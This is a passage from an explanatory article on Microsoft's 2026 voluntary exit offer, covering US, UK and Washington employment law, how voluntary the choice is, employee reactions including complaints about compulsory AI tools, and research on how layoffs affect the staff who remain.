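Two other deadlines support the link. The spring programme also gave employees just over 45 days to sign. In India, where the US law doesn't apply, The New Indian Express reported a deadline of 1 December, which is day 37 if 9 December is day 45.

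The Act also requires the employer to tell a group in writing who is eligible, including the job titles and ages of the people in the programme and the ages of others in the same job or unit who are not in it. After a layoff, a 58-year-old engineer can use these lists to see whether managers chose mostly older people. The lists reveal less when whole teams receive an offer, though they could still show that the excluded teams were younger.

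If an employer breaks these rules, the release doesn't prevent an age-discrimination claim. The Supreme Court decided in *Oubre v. Entergy* (1998) that an employee could sue without first returning the severance money. The release may still bar her other claims, because the Act covers only age discrimination.

Employees in a group layoff get the same 45 days to consider the agreement and seven days to revoke it. A laid-off employee who revokes gets back her right to sue and loses the severance, but her job still ends. Under the October offer as Avier describes it, an employee who revokes can also keep her job. The right to revoke is therefore worth more in a buyout, particularly to someone whose new employer withdraws a job offer in the second week of December.

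### Consultation in the United Kingdom

In the UK, an employer's duties also depend on how many redundancies it proposes. An employer that proposes to make 20 or more employees redundant at one establishment within 90 days must consult their representatives. Consultation must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies.

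In Britain, unlike in the United States, volunteers can count towards the threshold. In *Optare Group v TGWU* (2007), an employer facing a fall in work asked for volunteers before choosing the rest. The Employment Appeal Tribunal added the three volunteers to the 17 compulsory redundancies, which brought the total to the 20 that triggers the duty to consult. In *Birch v University of Liverpool* (1985), however, the Court of Appeal held that a university had not dismissed staff who took early retirement under its scheme, because they and the university had agreed to end the contracts.

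The October offer looks closer to the Liverpool case, because Microsoft says it is not trying to shrink significantly and has not announced any UK redundancies alongside the offer. It would look more like the Optare case if a British team already had a target for job cuts and Microsoft used volunteers to help meet it.

The number of UK departures could be large enough to matter. If a third of Microsoft's roughly 6,000 UK employees were eligible and 5 percent of them accepted, 100 people would leave, though perhaps from several establishments. Sky News asked Microsoft's UK press office how many people in the country were eligible, but the office gave no figure, Ingham reports.

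In the UK, a settlement agreement can waive most statutory employment rights only if the employee has taken advice on its terms and effect from an independent adviser, usually a solicitor. The conciliation service Acas recommends allowing at least ten days to consider a written offer, so a UK employee may have less time to decide than an American one.

### Unemployment benefit in Washington State

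In Washington, people who are laid off can normally claim unemployment benefits. Those who resign without good cause must normally first wait at least seven weeks and earn seven times their weekly benefit in a new job. A well-paid engineer's benefit is more than $1,000 a week for up to 26 weeks, so the difference could exceed $26,000.

State rules make an exception for people who volunteer for a layoff. It has three conditions:

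- The employer announces in writing that it plans to reduce its workforce and that employees can offer to be included.
- The employee offers to be one of them.
- The employer accepts her offer, which ends the job.

The first condition is the difficult one for Microsoft employees. According to Windows Central, Coleman's October memo described the offer as a way for organisations to adapt their workforce "to changing needs", which may not amount to announcing a reduction. Microsoft's statements that it doesn't plan to shrink much could weaken a claim further. The third condition may also be difficult if the company simply processes every signed agreement.

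The state's Employment Security Department decides each claim, and an employee would be unwise to count on the benefit before the department rules. The uncertainty matters little to the hypothetical engineer who starts another job in January. Her colleague, who expects to search for nine months, has one more reason to stay, because he could lose the whole benefit by volunteering but receive it if Microsoft laid him off.

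### How much choice an employee has

Coleman told staff that the offer gave people thinking about leaving "a new choice to make that transition now with support". US courts have a test for whether such a choice is voluntary. In *Henn v. National Geographic Society* (1987), advertising salesmen who had accepted early retirement argued that they had feared losing their jobs if they stayed. The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected their age-discrimination claims. It asked whether employees had information about the consequences of their choice, whether the employer had committed fraud or other misconduct, and whether the employees could say no.

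Microsoft's employees can clearly decline the offer, and those in the United States reportedly have more than six weeks to decide. They know much less about what will happen if they decline. In July Coleman warned of "more changes ahead" and told staff they could hold Microsoft to two commitments each time: it would make the hard changes its customers needed, and it would support the people affected. Neither commitment limits how many jobs the company may cut.

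The offer also left the remaining staff unsure of their jobs, since Microsoft did not rule out further layoffs and only its executives know whether any are planned. An employee in finance has to guess whether she will be laid off, even though the company may already have a budget that depends on further layoffs.

Nadella's remarks during the decision period gave employees more to worry about. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Nadella Says AI Is Changing Teams Amid Exit Offer* (2026) cites an interview published on 16 November in which he said the offer gave workers more choice as AI changed how teams operate. He also said that team sizes and workflows would change. A week before the reported deadline, Arshad's *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (2026) reported Nadella's view that not every team had "got the memo" on AI. An engineer in a team of 40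 could reasonably take this as a forecast about her team, although smaller teams don't have to mean fewer engineers if the company creates more teams.

The terms considerably reduce the pressure to leave, because an employee laid off later on Microsoft's present standard terms would get about the same package. Microsoft has not publicly threatened a worse package later, which would be a more effective way to frighten people into leaving. Ingham reports that a spokesperson, asked about the possibility of all 60,000 leaving, said "we would never want that".

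But standard severance is a company policy, and US law doesn't generally require employers to pay it. Microsoft could make its next package smaller, or dismiss people for poor performance without severance, as it did with some employees in early 2025. Employees who think this is likely to happen to them have the least freedom to refuse the offer, and they often have the worst prospects elsewhere. Leaving can be a bad option for them and still be better than staying, whereas an engineer with another job waiting would do well either way.

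On balance, the offer is voluntary in the legal sense and for most of the people who received it. The main reason to doubt this is that they must decide without knowing the company's plans. Microsoft could remove much of this doubt by promising the participating teams no layoffs for a fixed period, or by guaranteeing the same severance to anyone it lays off within a year.

### What employees and campaigners said

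The campaign group What We Will planned an online meeting for Microsoft workers on 7 December, two days before the deadline. Its *Microsoft Workers Solidarity Call* describes the decision as a choice between leaving on one's own terms and staying "amid uncertainty" about future layoffs. The group offered a guide to the offer's terms, a discussion for "Fence-Sitters" and another called "Organizing Your Anger". One planned speaker, a Microsoft video game worker, was to discuss how joining a union had improved job security.

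The existence of a group for the undecided is consistent with the decision being hard, but the page doesn't show how many employees feel pressured to leave. What We Will is campaigning for workers to have more say over AI, and people who join its meeting are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. It is not a union, and the page doesn't give a union's position on the offer.

Unions represent some of Microsoft's game developers and testers in the United States. Employers there normally have to bargain with a union before offering severance terms to its members, so unionised Xbox staff may get the offer later, on different terms or not at all. Unionised employees can therefore have less individual choice in a buyout but more bargaining power.

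An open letter from current and former employees attracted wider attention in November. The signatories, who called themselves "concerned Microsoft workers", said working at the company was "joyless and demoralising" for many, Kanchwala reports in *Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising*. They blamed heavy workloads, repeated reorganisations and the risk that AI would replace them. They also complained that Microsoft pushed staff to use AI tools in nearly every part of their jobs, often with little training, and that they then had to fix the results.

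*Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026) quotes the letter's claim that "Enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse." The signatories asked Microsoft to involve employees in decisions about AI and to stop linking AI use to rewards or reprimands. They also made demands about the climate and the communities around data centres.

The October offer drew new attention to the letter, but Kanchwala does not present the letter as a response to the offer. Its main complaints are about how people work rather than how they leave. That makes it more relevant to the employees who stay, because a buyout doesn't end the compulsory use of AI tools or reduce workloads, and could make workloads heavier. Like the angry posts of 2023 and 2025, though, the letter can't show how common such views are.

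### Productivity after colleagues lose their jobs

Controlled research gives a better idea of how layoffs affect the people who remain. *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behaviour on Worker Productivity* (Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment in which the researchers set up a call centre and hired people to work two shifts. In one group, they dismissed some workers between the shifts and told the rest that this was to save money. They compared those who stayed with workers in two control groups with no such dismissals.

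Productivity among the remaining workers fell by 12 percent, although their pay and task had not changed. In an ordinary company, people may work less after a layoff because they expect to be next, or work harder to avoid it. Neither motive applied here, because everyone knew the job would end after the second shift. The evidence pointed to a reaction against the employer's unfair treatment of their colleagues.

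If unfairness is the cause, a buyout should do less damage, because the people who leave agree to go and are paid for it. That prediction is reasonable, but the experiment did not include a buyout. Its participants were also temporary staff doing a simple job over two shifts. The 12 percent fall can't be applied directly to engineers at Microsoft, who may stay for years and whose output is much harder to measure.

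Fear can raise or lower effort. *Layoffs, Job Insecurity, and Survivors' Work Effort* (Brockner et al., 1992) reports a survey of a retail chain's employees after layoffs. Employees who felt moderately insecure reported a larger increase in effort than those who felt very safe or very unsafe. A warning such as Coleman's could therefore make some people work harder for a while. However, the employees reported their own effort, and people worried about their jobs have reason to exaggerate it.

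### Resignations after a layoff

A layoff can also lead remaining employees to resign. In *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs*, Trevor and Nyberg (2008) compared the size of companies' job cuts with their rates of voluntary resignation afterwards, accounting for other influences such as pay and benefits. Their data came from companies that had applied for a place on Fortune's list of the best employers.

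Cutting 1 percent of the workforce was associated with a rise of about 31 percent in the resignation rate. The rate was about 10.4 percent a year at companies with no layoffs and 15.5 percent at companies that had cut a tenth of their staff, so most of the increase came with the first small cut. This suggests that a layoff changes how employees see their employer even when nearly all of them keep their jobs.

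Microsoft's July layoff covered 2.1 percent of its workforce. If its attrition rate would otherwise have been 8 percent, as in the earlier example, a 31 percent increase would mean about 5,400 extra resignations in a year among the remaining 218,000 employees, more than the 4,800 jobs it cut. The true number could be far smaller, since Microsoft has made layoffs so often that its usual attrition rate may already include their effect. A weak job market would also reduce resignations.

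Trevor and Nyberg's evidence is less reliable than evidence from an experiment. A company that cuts jobs often has other problems, such as falling sales, that would make people leave anyway, and statistical controls may not fully account for them. Trevor and Nyberg found a weaker link between job cuts and resignations at companies with practices that employees were likely to see as fair, including formal ways to raise a grievance. This agrees with the call-centre result and suggests that the way Microsoft carries out a layoff can affect how many of the remaining staff quit.

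### Few direct comparisons with buyouts

Few studies compare the staff who remain after a buyout with those who remain after an otherwise similar layoff. The comparison is hard because employers don't choose between the two at random. A company that can afford generous exits may also have happier staff because it is profitable.

Isaksson and Johansson (2000) studied a similar question in *Adaptation to Continued Work and Early Retirement Following Downsizing*, surveying older employees of a Swedish insurance company who had either taken early retirement or stayed. In both groups, people who felt the decision had been their own tended to be more satisfied afterwards. This supports Coleman's emphasis on choice, but only for employees who feel they have one. People may also remember a decision as freer if it turned out well.

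Buyouts could encourage later resignations in a way that layoffs don't. When a respected engineer volunteers to leave, her teammates learn that she thinks she can do better elsewhere, whereas they learn little about whether other employers are hiring when a manager chooses who goes. *Turnover Contagion* (Felps et al., 2009) studied 45 branches of a bank and 1,038 departments of a hospitality company, and found that employees were more likely to quit when their co-workers were looking for other jobs, even after accounting for the employees' own attitudes to their work.

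None of those co-workers was responding to a buyout, so the size of any such effect at Microsoft is unknown. It would probably be strongest in small teams that lose several people at once, where the remaining engineers would also have practical reasons to leave. If two members of a team of ten accept the offer and nobody replaces them, the other eight have a quarter more work on average, without the severance their former colleagues received.
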